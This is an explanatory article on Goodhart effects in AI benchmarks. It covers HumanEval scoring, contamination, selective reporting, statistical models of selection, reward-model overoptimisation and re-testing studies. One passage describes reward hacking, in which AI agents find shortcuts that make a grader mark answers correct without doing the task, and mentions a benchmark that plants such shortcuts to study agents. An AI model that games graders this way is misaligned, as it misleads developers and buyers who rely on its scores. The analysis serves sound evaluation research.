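# Goodhart effects when AI benchmarks become targets of optimisation

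## What a benchmark measures and how it becomes a target

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare models. They give each model the same tasks, score the answers and often publish the results as a public ranking, called a leaderboard. People care about a score mainly as an indication of a broader ability. For example, they use a model's score on 164 programming exercises as a quick indication of whether it can write working software.

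Once money and reputation depend on a benchmark score, developers have a reason to raise it by any means that work, including ones that don't make the model more useful. Economists and social scientists described the same pattern in the 1970s, and it is usually called Goodhart's law. In AI, benchmark gaming ("benchmaxxing" in slang) means doing things that raise a model's score or rank more than they raise the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

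### From tasks to a rank

HumanEval is a small coding benchmark that is far too easy for current models, but its parts are easy to see. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. The benchmark has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12.

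A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the answer is correct. HumanEval's grader is a program that runs the model's code on unit tests, small checks that compare the function's output with the known right output. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the code must pass all of them. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparing the code with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job. When they measured similarity of wording, failing programs were often closer to the reference solution than working ones were. Larger coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which draws on real software repairs, also rely on tests.

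The harness is the set of prompts, tools, software and limits used to test the model. HumanEval's harness presents each problem in a set format, cuts the model off when it starts writing a new function, and runs the code in a sealed environment to prevent damage. The harness also sets the number of attempts, which greatly affects the score. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one success.

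To estimate such figures, Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 programs per problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and worked out the chance that at least one of *k* programs drawn from the 200 would pass:

pass@k = average over all problems of (1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k))

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* draws are failures. A problem on which 20 of the 200 programs pass contributes 10% to the one-attempt score and about 66% to the ten-attempt score, though the model is the same.

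The last step is to rank models by their scores. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, ahead of GPT-J, a freely available model, at 11.4%, and GPT-3 at 0%. Strictly speaking, a score describes a model and its harness together, so a different harness can change the ranking. *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% on HumanEval for a system that ran OpenAI's later model GPT-4 inside a multi-agent framework, well above GPT-4 by itself.

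The score is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the underlying goal, which here is usefulness in real programming. The gap between the two was visible from the start. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to simple interview questions and noted that real programming often involves repeated attempts and bug fixes. A HumanEval score can still be informative if models that do well on short exercises also tend to do well on larger jobs, but that correlation may not hold once developers start optimising for the exercises themselves.

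### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were beginning to use the quantity of money to guide policy. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for a measure of money that had moved in step with national income and tried to keep that measure on target. Each country tended to pick the measure whose relationship with income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen.

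He attributed much of the British case to a change in the banks' behaviour. After lending ceilings were lifted in 1971, banks competed for deposits by paying more interest, so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Broad money, which includes such deposits, grew far faster than incomes could explain, while narrow money kept its old relationship with the economy.

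At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and said he based it only on limited observation. He thinks it contains the core of the Lucas critique but is a little more general. That critique, by the economist Robert Lucas, is that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so past patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Authorities that set a target also want to be seen to meet it, and may do nothing when they notice someone manipulating the figure.

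In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, later reprinted in a journal, the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (2011) proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, police treated burglars more leniently if they confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. This made both the statistic less accurate and the treatment of burglars less just. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

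Campbell's example from Texarkana is the closest to AI. Private contractors tutored children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each child's gain on an achievement test. They turned out to be teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. Most people found this scandalous. It was less clear whether drilling the children on similar questions from other tests would have been acceptable, and Campbell described that as still under debate.

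The popular wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on a similar formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her example was that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes between them.

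The three statements make different claims, though people often treat them as one law. Goodhart described what happens to a relationship between two quantities when a policymaker relies on it. Campbell added that the activity itself is harmed, and treated both effects as matters of degree. Strathern's statement covers any measure and doesn't allow for degrees. Taken literally, it would make a benchmark worthless as soon as a developer aimed at it, which is too strong. For AI, Goodhart's version predicts that scores will become a poorer guide to usefulness, and Campbell's also predicts that developers will put effort into the wrong things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later distinguished several ways the failure can happen.

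### Why scores become targets

Benchmarks affected funding from early on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they grew from a tool for funding decisions into the main way of evaluating models, so that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that poor results in 1987 on a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. It credits a neural network's 2012 victory on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with helping to end the slump.

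Commercial stakes came later. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that chief executives now quote their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders, and that an underdog's success on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world. Companies therefore want good scores when they launch a model. Buyers rely on scores too, since few can try every model on their own work. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, warn that contradictory rankings make it harder to select a model, which suggests that people use rankings to choose one.

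The pressure to score well affects how developers choose training data. A team has to choose among many possible mixtures of text, code and exercises, and it can use a benchmark to compare them quickly. If the team repeatedly keeps whatever raises the score, the model will gradually become fitted to the benchmark, even if nobody intends to game it.

### Four ways to raise a score without reaching the goal

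Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) reports an exact-match search that found one HumanEval problem in the training data. Chen and colleagues had written HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid contamination, because GitHub already held more than ten collections of solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. They then published HumanEval on GitHub, where anyone gathering code for a later model could pick it up. Exact matching also misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work, and test material can enter training data through datasets derived from a benchmark. Accidental contamination is not cheating, but it can make a score as unreliable as deliberate training on test questions does.

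Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task in the test, though not the test items, when training a model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and state that the practice is "not a malpractice". In an early example, OpenAI trained a second version of Codex further on correct, self-contained functions, the kind of program that HumanEval calls for, and its one-attempt score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Developers can train on the test task while taking care to avoid contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes checking 1,535 training tasks for AI agents against 3,251 benchmark items for copies and close paraphrases. Training on the test task raises the question that Campbell left open about Texarkana. The extra practice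 may well make a model better at such tasks, which is a real but limited gain. The higher score misleads readers when they take it for a gain in general ability, or compare the model with one that had no such practice.

In selective reporting, a developer measures several models or settings and publishes only the best result. Chance plays some part in every score, so the highest of several tends to overstate the model's ability. Chen and colleagues disclosed that they did this on a small scale for a rival model, GPT-Neo, reporting its best result from three randomness settings. Running many tests and openly picking the best breaks no rule, but hiding the rest breaks the ordinary norms of honest reporting. Whether it also breaks a leaderboard's written rules depends on the leaderboard.

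The last route is to exploit the grader by getting an answer marked correct without doing the task. A program that recognised HumanEval's test inputs and returned stored answers would pass every test and be useless for anything else. When AI agents find such shortcuts themselves, researchers call it reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* plants similar shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measures how agents behave. The score is wrong whether a developer builds in the shortcut or a model finds it during a test. Building it in is cheating, but when a model finds it, the developer may not know, and the benchmark's rules may not mention it.

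### Real progress and confounding

A rising score can also mean that models are getting better. Researchers competed intensely on ImageNet for nearly a decade, and by Hardt's account higher scores continued to reflect real improvements throughout. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, so ImageNet was a poor guide to how well a design would do on other data, though it remained a good guide to which design was better.

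That reassurance is weaker for language models. The ImageNet designs learned from the same training images, whereas developers of language models each gather their own data, much of it from the web, and outsiders rarely know what it contains. This makes confounding possible. A confounder is a factor that affects both a supposed cause and an outcome, and so distorts the estimated effect of one on the other. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. To learn whether foot size itself matters, one would have to compare children of the same age.

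Preparation for the test can confound comparisons between language models. If developers train newer models on more material resembling the test, those models' higher scores reflect both better models and better preparation. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed beats a stronger one who did not. On HumanEval, with one attempt per problem, the first version of Codex scored 28.8% in 2021, and GPT-4 in a multi-agent framework scored 90.2% in 2023. A more capable model and a more elaborate harness both contributed to the rise. Practice on similar exercises and some leaked questions may also have contributed, and the two scores don't show how much each factor mattered.

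## The statistics of selecting on an imperfect measure

The HumanEval scores of Codex and GPT-4 mix ability with other things, such as practice on similar exercises and a better harness. A simple way to study such a mixture is to split the score in two:

M = G + ξ

A model's score, M, is the sum of the underlying goal, G, measured in the same units, and a discrepancy, ξ (xi). The discrepancy includes luck and the effect of leaked answers. A buyer or developer sees only M and picks the models with high scores. How good those models really are depends on how ξ varies between models, and especially on how often it is very large.

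### How much of a lead is real

Suppose that G and ξ are independent, so that knowing a model's quality does not help predict its discrepancy. Suppose also that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, and that G has variance 1. A model with G = 1 is then one standard deviation better than average.

To find the average quality of the models that score *m*, subtract a fraction *b* of the score from G, and choose *b* so that the remainder, G − bM, has no correlation with M. The covariance of G with M is 1, because ξ is independent of G. The variance of M is 1 + Var(ξ). So

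Cov(G − bM, M) = 1 − b(1 + Var(ξ)) = 0, which gives b = 1 / (1 + Var(ξ))

For variables that are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, and

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + Var(ξ))

The left-hand side is the average of G among models that score *m*. On average, half of a lead in score reflects a real difference in G when Var(ξ) = 1, and a fifth does when Var(ξ) = 4.

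If two models' scores differ by 2 and Var(ξ) = 1, the expected gap in quality is 1, and the higher-scoring model is better with a probability of about 84%. If Var(ξ) = 4, the expected gap is 0.4 and the probability is about 62%. In both cases the gap in scores is larger than the expected gap in quality, but the higher-scoring model is still more likely to be the better one. Stricter selection also keeps helping, because a higher *m* always means a higher expected G.

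### When large discrepancies are rare

Now let ξ be 10 for a random 1% of models and 0 for the rest. The 1% might be models whose training data contained the answer key. The variance of ξ is 0.99, almost the same as in the example where half of a lead was real. The correlation between score and quality across all models is about 0.71 in both cases, so someone who checked only that correlation could not tell them apart.

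Selection gives very different results, though. The top 10% by score includes all the models with the bonus, which make up a tenth of the group and have an average quality of 0. The rest are the best 9.1% of the ordinary models, whose quality averages 1.80. The whole group therefore averages 0.9 × 1.80 + 0.1 × 0, or about 1.6. The top 1% consists almost entirely of models with the bonus, so its quality averages about 0, no better than a random draw.

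| Share selected by score | Average G, normal ξ with variance 1 | Average G, ξ = 10 for 1% of models |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Top 5% | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| Top 2% | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | about 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1.75 |

When discrepancies are rare, mild selection works better than it does with normal noise, because most scores are exactly right. But selection stops working at the very top, the part of a leaderboard that attracts the most attention. On a leaderboard of 100 models, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bonus, and a model with the bonus almost certainly comes first, even if its true quality is ordinary. Quality recovers in the top 0.1% only because every affected model has the same bonus, so the score ranks them correctly among themselves.

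### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this kind of selection in general. They keep only the highest-scoring candidates and track how the correlation between the measure M and the goal G changes within that group as it shrinks. They call it weak Goodhart when the correlation goes to zero, so that pushing the score higher becomes useless, and strong Goodhart when the correlation turns negative, so that a higher score does harm.

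Which of them occurs depends largely on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become rare. An extreme score needs a high G, a high ξ or some of both. If both are normal with variance 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from G = 3 and ξ = 3 than from G = 0 and ξ = 6, because the normal curve drops steeply. Top scorers therefore tend to have a high G as well as a high ξ. Under a power law, the density of ξ falls only as x^(−β). With β = 4, a discrepancy twice as large is only 16 times rarer. An extreme score then most likely comes from one huge discrepancy, unless G also has a heavy tail.

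The correlation can become negative because a weak model needs a larger discrepancy than a strong one to pass the same threshold. Under a power law, discrepancies that exceed a large value *x* do so by x / (β − 2) on average. This average excess grows with *x*, so among the models that pass, the weaker ones tend to have higher scores.

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Let G be uniform between 0 and 1 and let ξ be exponential with mean 0.1. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it further changes neither the expected overshoot nor the mix of good and bad models that pass. The average quality of the selected models reaches 0.90 at about the top 10% and stays there under stricter selection.

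These are the main results for ξ independent of G:

| Goal G | Discrepancy ξ | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Zero once the threshold reaches 1 | Levels off below 1 |
| Normal | Normal | Positive, falls very slowly to zero | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, β > 3 and β ≠ 4 | Turns negative, then approaches zero | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
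| Power law with exponent γ > 3 | Power law, β > γ | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
| Power law, γ > β + 1 and γ ≠ β + 2 | Power law, β > 3 | Turns negative, then approaches zero | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the last result for every γ above β, but the constant in their formula has the required sign only when γ exceeds β by more than 1. They also ran numerical calculations for a log-normal discrepancy, whose tail is heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law. Average quality rose, fell and rose again, as in the rare-discrepancy example, though they warn that the calculations may not be reliable.

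Definitions of the regimes differ between papers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify cases by the average goal as well as the correlation. They call a case benign if the correlation vanishes but the average goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong only if it falls to its minimum. The normal case is benign under these definitions. A uniform goal with a power-law discrepancy is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

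Whether G and ξ are independent matters as much as the tail of ξ. If they are jointly normal with covariance *c*, the real share of a lead is (1 + c) / (1 + Var(ξ) + 2c). Suppose Var(ξ) = 4 and developers of weaker models game the benchmark harder, so that c = −1.5. The share is then −0.25, so models with higher scores are worse on average, although neither tail is heavy. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by requiring G to vary more than ξ. The result can be much worse if the tail of ξ is heaviest for the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selection drives the average goal towards minus infinity, even though ξ has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of quality.

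Some of these conditions are easier to check for a real benchmark than others. An evaluator can estimate the part of ξ that comes from chance by rerunning the test or counting the questions. The tail is much harder to estimate, because that requires a trustworthy measure of G for the few models at the top. If 1% of models have a huge discrepancy, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Independence is doubtful because developers choose how much to prepare for a test, and their choice may depend on how good their model is.

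The theorems also fit ordinary scores poorly. Most benchmarks stop at 100%, so ξ can be enormous only if G is enormously bad, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note for any score with an upper limit. The theorems describe a limit that may be far away. In one of their examples with two power laws, harm began only when selection reached about one candidate in 4 million, and no leaderboard has nearly that many candidates. For a typical leaderboard, the example with a rare bonus is probably a better guide than the limiting results.

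Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of ξ or the point at which optimisation starts to do harm. They regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default and want a limit on optimisation. Their argument that the tail is unknown is convincing, and it applies to benchmarks too. But not knowing the tail is a weak reason to assume that it is heavy, and they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

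### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These statistical models only cover selection among candidates that already exist. Developers also change their AI models in response to a benchmark, which can break the link between score and goal in other ways. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the normal example, where selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. If 20 equally good models each have a 70% chance of solving any of HumanEval's 164 problems, and their luck is independent, the highest score among them will average about 77%. Manheim and Garrabrant say that only an exact measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes it as apparently the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. The two views are compatible because the noise is always there, but anyone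 who knows its variance can shrink the scores accordingly.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the relationship was only an approximation learned from a narrow range of cases, or because the process that produces the scores changes. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. A higher score indicates more knowledge up to about 97%, but beyond that a model can gain only by reproducing the key's errors. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

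Causal Goodhart arises when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Among models that haven't been trained in test-taking, those that know more tend to do better on multiple-choice questions. Training a model to eliminate unlikely options will raise its score without adding to its knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills, which probably weakens the correlation between their scores on two different tests. The pupils may be no worse off, but their scores are less informative.

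Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a developer who knows that a buyer chooses models by leaderboard rank trains on leaked questions. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which someone exploits a measure already in use from "cobra effects", in which the incentive itself causes the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An adversary can also use the other variants. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best result, for instance, is deliberately exploiting regressional noise.

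The four variants of Goodhart's law need different remedies. Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the noise that causes regressional Goodhart, but it doesn't help when a developer has the answers to all of them.

### Over-optimising a reward model

These effects are hard to observe on a real benchmark because nobody observes G. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using an artificial goal. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models to train chatbots, with the score serving as a proxy for what people want.

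Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the "gold" standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

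They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. The gold score R followed these curves:

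best-of-*n*: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

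One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 attempts and a small proxy, the winning answer was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 attempts, an answer about a tornado won with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 attempts, an answer about a pothole won, with a gold score of 0.55. The fall in gold score is clear only as an average over many questions. The gold standard is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole slightly above the correct answer, a sponge.

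Larger proxies and more training data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion made little difference to where the gold score peaked. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

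Gao and colleagues prove the selection formula above and use it to interpret the curve. Independent normal noise makes the proxy overstate the gain but cannot make the gold score fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers might keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

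This is good evidence that optimising a proxy can make things worse, and that the decline can be smooth enough to predict. It is weaker evidence about people's actual preferences. The proxies learned from another reward model, so they may share its mistakes, and the experiment leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people want. Benchmarks are also optimised differently from reward models, since developers don't usually search 60,000 versions of a model for the highest score.

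*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same artificial gold standard and found that combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors have a light tail, loosening the penalty for moving away from the original model can lead to arbitrarily large real gains. If the tail is heavy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is mildly reassuring about those models but doesn't show that the same is true of benchmarks.

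Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log C, D)

where C is the number of comparisons and D is the permitted KL divergence. If data is the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The measured peaks fitted the square root of log C closely, explaining 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. Plain log C fitted almost as well there, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The practical implication is that optimisation should increase only as fast as the logarithm of the data. Beyond that, it increasingly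 exploits the proxy's errors.

### When a proxy still helps

The gold score rose before it fell, so the proxy was useful for a while. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their starting point is an agent that chooses a policy, or way of acting, with no information about its environment or about what its designer wants. V₀ is the best average value such an agent can achieve. The designer then supplies a proxy, and the agent chooses policies by maximising

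λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the uninformed choice)

A small λ keeps the agent close to its starting point, so λ measures how hard it optimises. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. It also assumes that the best uninformed policies, though equally good on average, sometimes differ in true value once the environment and the designer's wishes are fixed. Under these assumptions, for any positive amount of information about the true goal, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than V₀ at some λ above zero.

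This result counts against taking Strathern's sentence literally, but it guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. A particular benchmark may not be one, and the gain may be tiny.

The same paper has an opposing theorem about agents that maximise the proxy without limit. To keep such an agent above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true goal. That minimum becomes enormous if even a capable agent has only a small chance of bringing about any particular outcome. The proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. This assumption is severe because people and models do generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the proxy would often still need too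 much information to supply.

Together, the two theorems support using benchmark scores in moderation, for example to draw up a shortlist instead of picking the single top model. They don't show how strict selection can be before it backfires. In the rare-discrepancy example, average quality peaked when about the top 5% were selected and collapsed under stricter selection, but finding that peak required knowing ξ exactly. Gao and colleagues could locate their peak only because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy.

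## Re-testing models on new questions

A fresh set of questions is the nearest substitute for a gold score on a real benchmark. Researchers write new questions using the same method as the old ones, give both sets to the same models and compare the results. A model that has learned the old questions rather than the skill they test should do worse on the new ones.

The comparison covers both a model's score, which might fall from 80% to 68%, and its rank among other models, which can stay the same even if every score falls. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs the ranks to be right, while someone deciding whether a model is accurate enough to read X-rays needs the score to be right.

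A lower score on new questions doesn't prove that anyone overfitted to the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the score change that comes from fitting models to the particular questions in the old test, and it is the only part that is a Goodhart effect. The distribution gap appears if the new questions are systematically harder or easier despite efforts to match them. Sampling error comes from which questions happened to be chosen for the new set. It is small when the test is large, at most about one point either way with 10,000 questions. The adaptivity and distribution gaps are very hard to separate using a single model.

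### How reusing a test set inflates scores

Researchers normally hold back some data from training and use it only for testing. Such a holdout gives a strong guarantee if nobody uses its results to design the models. Suppose researchers fix *k* models in advance and test them on *n* random questions. The probability that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 questions, there is at least a 95% probability that a single model's score is within 2.1 points of its true value. For 1,000 models, there is the same probability that all the scores are within 3.6 points of their true values. Testing many models therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

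In practice, people look at the scores and then design the next model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this voids the guarantee, because the new model is no longer independent of the test data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad the result can be in contests like those on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants see the test questions but not the answers, and submit lists of predicted answers as often as the rules allow. Kaggle scores each list on one part of the hidden answers for a public leaderboard, and uses the other part for the final, private ranking.

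The attack needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the public part of the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores about 50%, typically give or take 0.8 points. The entrant keeps the lists that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them. The vote combines the lists' small advantages on the public questions. By a rough calculation, the combined entry will score about 61% on the public leaderboard but only about 50% on the private one. In general, with k submissions and n public questions, the attack inflates the public score roughly in proportion to √(k/n). For k models fixed in advance, the error grows only as √(log k / n).

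The Ladder is a leaderboard rule that limits what entrants learn from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% is shown as 80%, and so is one that scores 50%. The entrant can't tell the two results apart, so they can't build up a higher score by keeping changes that gained a fraction of a point by chance.

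The proof works by counting. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of different sequences of feedback that an entrant could receive, and so the number of models that could result. Blum and Hardt apply the guarantee for fixed models to all of them at once. With a suitable margin, the error of the best displayed score is at most on the order of

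(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

They also prove that no rule can do better than √(log k / n) in the worst case. A practical version sets the margin automatically by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error.

Applying this version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality hardly changed the rankings. That contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed. An entrant with several accounts can still get around some of the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

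The Ladder works only while the answers are hidden. HumanEval's tests and solutions are public, so a developer can score a model on them privately any number of times, or train on them.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, many researchers expected to find heavy overfitting on the main image benchmarks. Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures. For ImageNet, they took new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original team had used, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Crowd workers then picked out the suitable images, following instructions that closely matched the original ones.

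Every model did worse on the new images. Scores fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The top ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses, fell by an amount equivalent to about five years of progress.

The rankings barely changed, though. The model ranked first on the original ImageNet test came third on the new images and the one ranked fourth came first, but their new scores were practically equal. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was 64th both times. Later models also lost fewer points than earlier ones. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If years of tuning had produced gains only on the old images, later models should have lost more.

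The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They tested this by building three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. In one version, the share of crowd workers who had selected each image roughly matched the original test, and scores fell by 12 points on average. Another used the images workers had selected most often, and scores rose by 2 points. The choice of images alone therefore changed scores by 14 points, which is more than the 12-point fall.

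They also offered a simple model of how difficulty affects scores. Give each AI model a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty through the normal curve Φ, then

score = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new test is harder on average but has the same spread, Φ⁻¹(score) falls by the same amount for every model. This fits the published CIFAR-10 figures remarkably well:

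| Rank on the old CIFAR-10 test | Old score | New score | Fall in points | Fall in Φ⁻¹(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| 31 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The table shows that later models lost fewer points mostly because they were closer to 100%, where the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points. The slope of 1.7 is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than it first appears. But the nearly constant fall in the last column gives no sign that later models had overfitted more than earlier ones. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't rule out overfitting that affected every model about equally.

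Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner test because the public and private answers come from the same pool, so there is no distribution gap. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Roelofs compared public and private scores in about a hundred competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarises the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public scores predicted the private ranking remarkably well, even though thousands of teams can enter a single contest, and describes the finding as deeply surprising.

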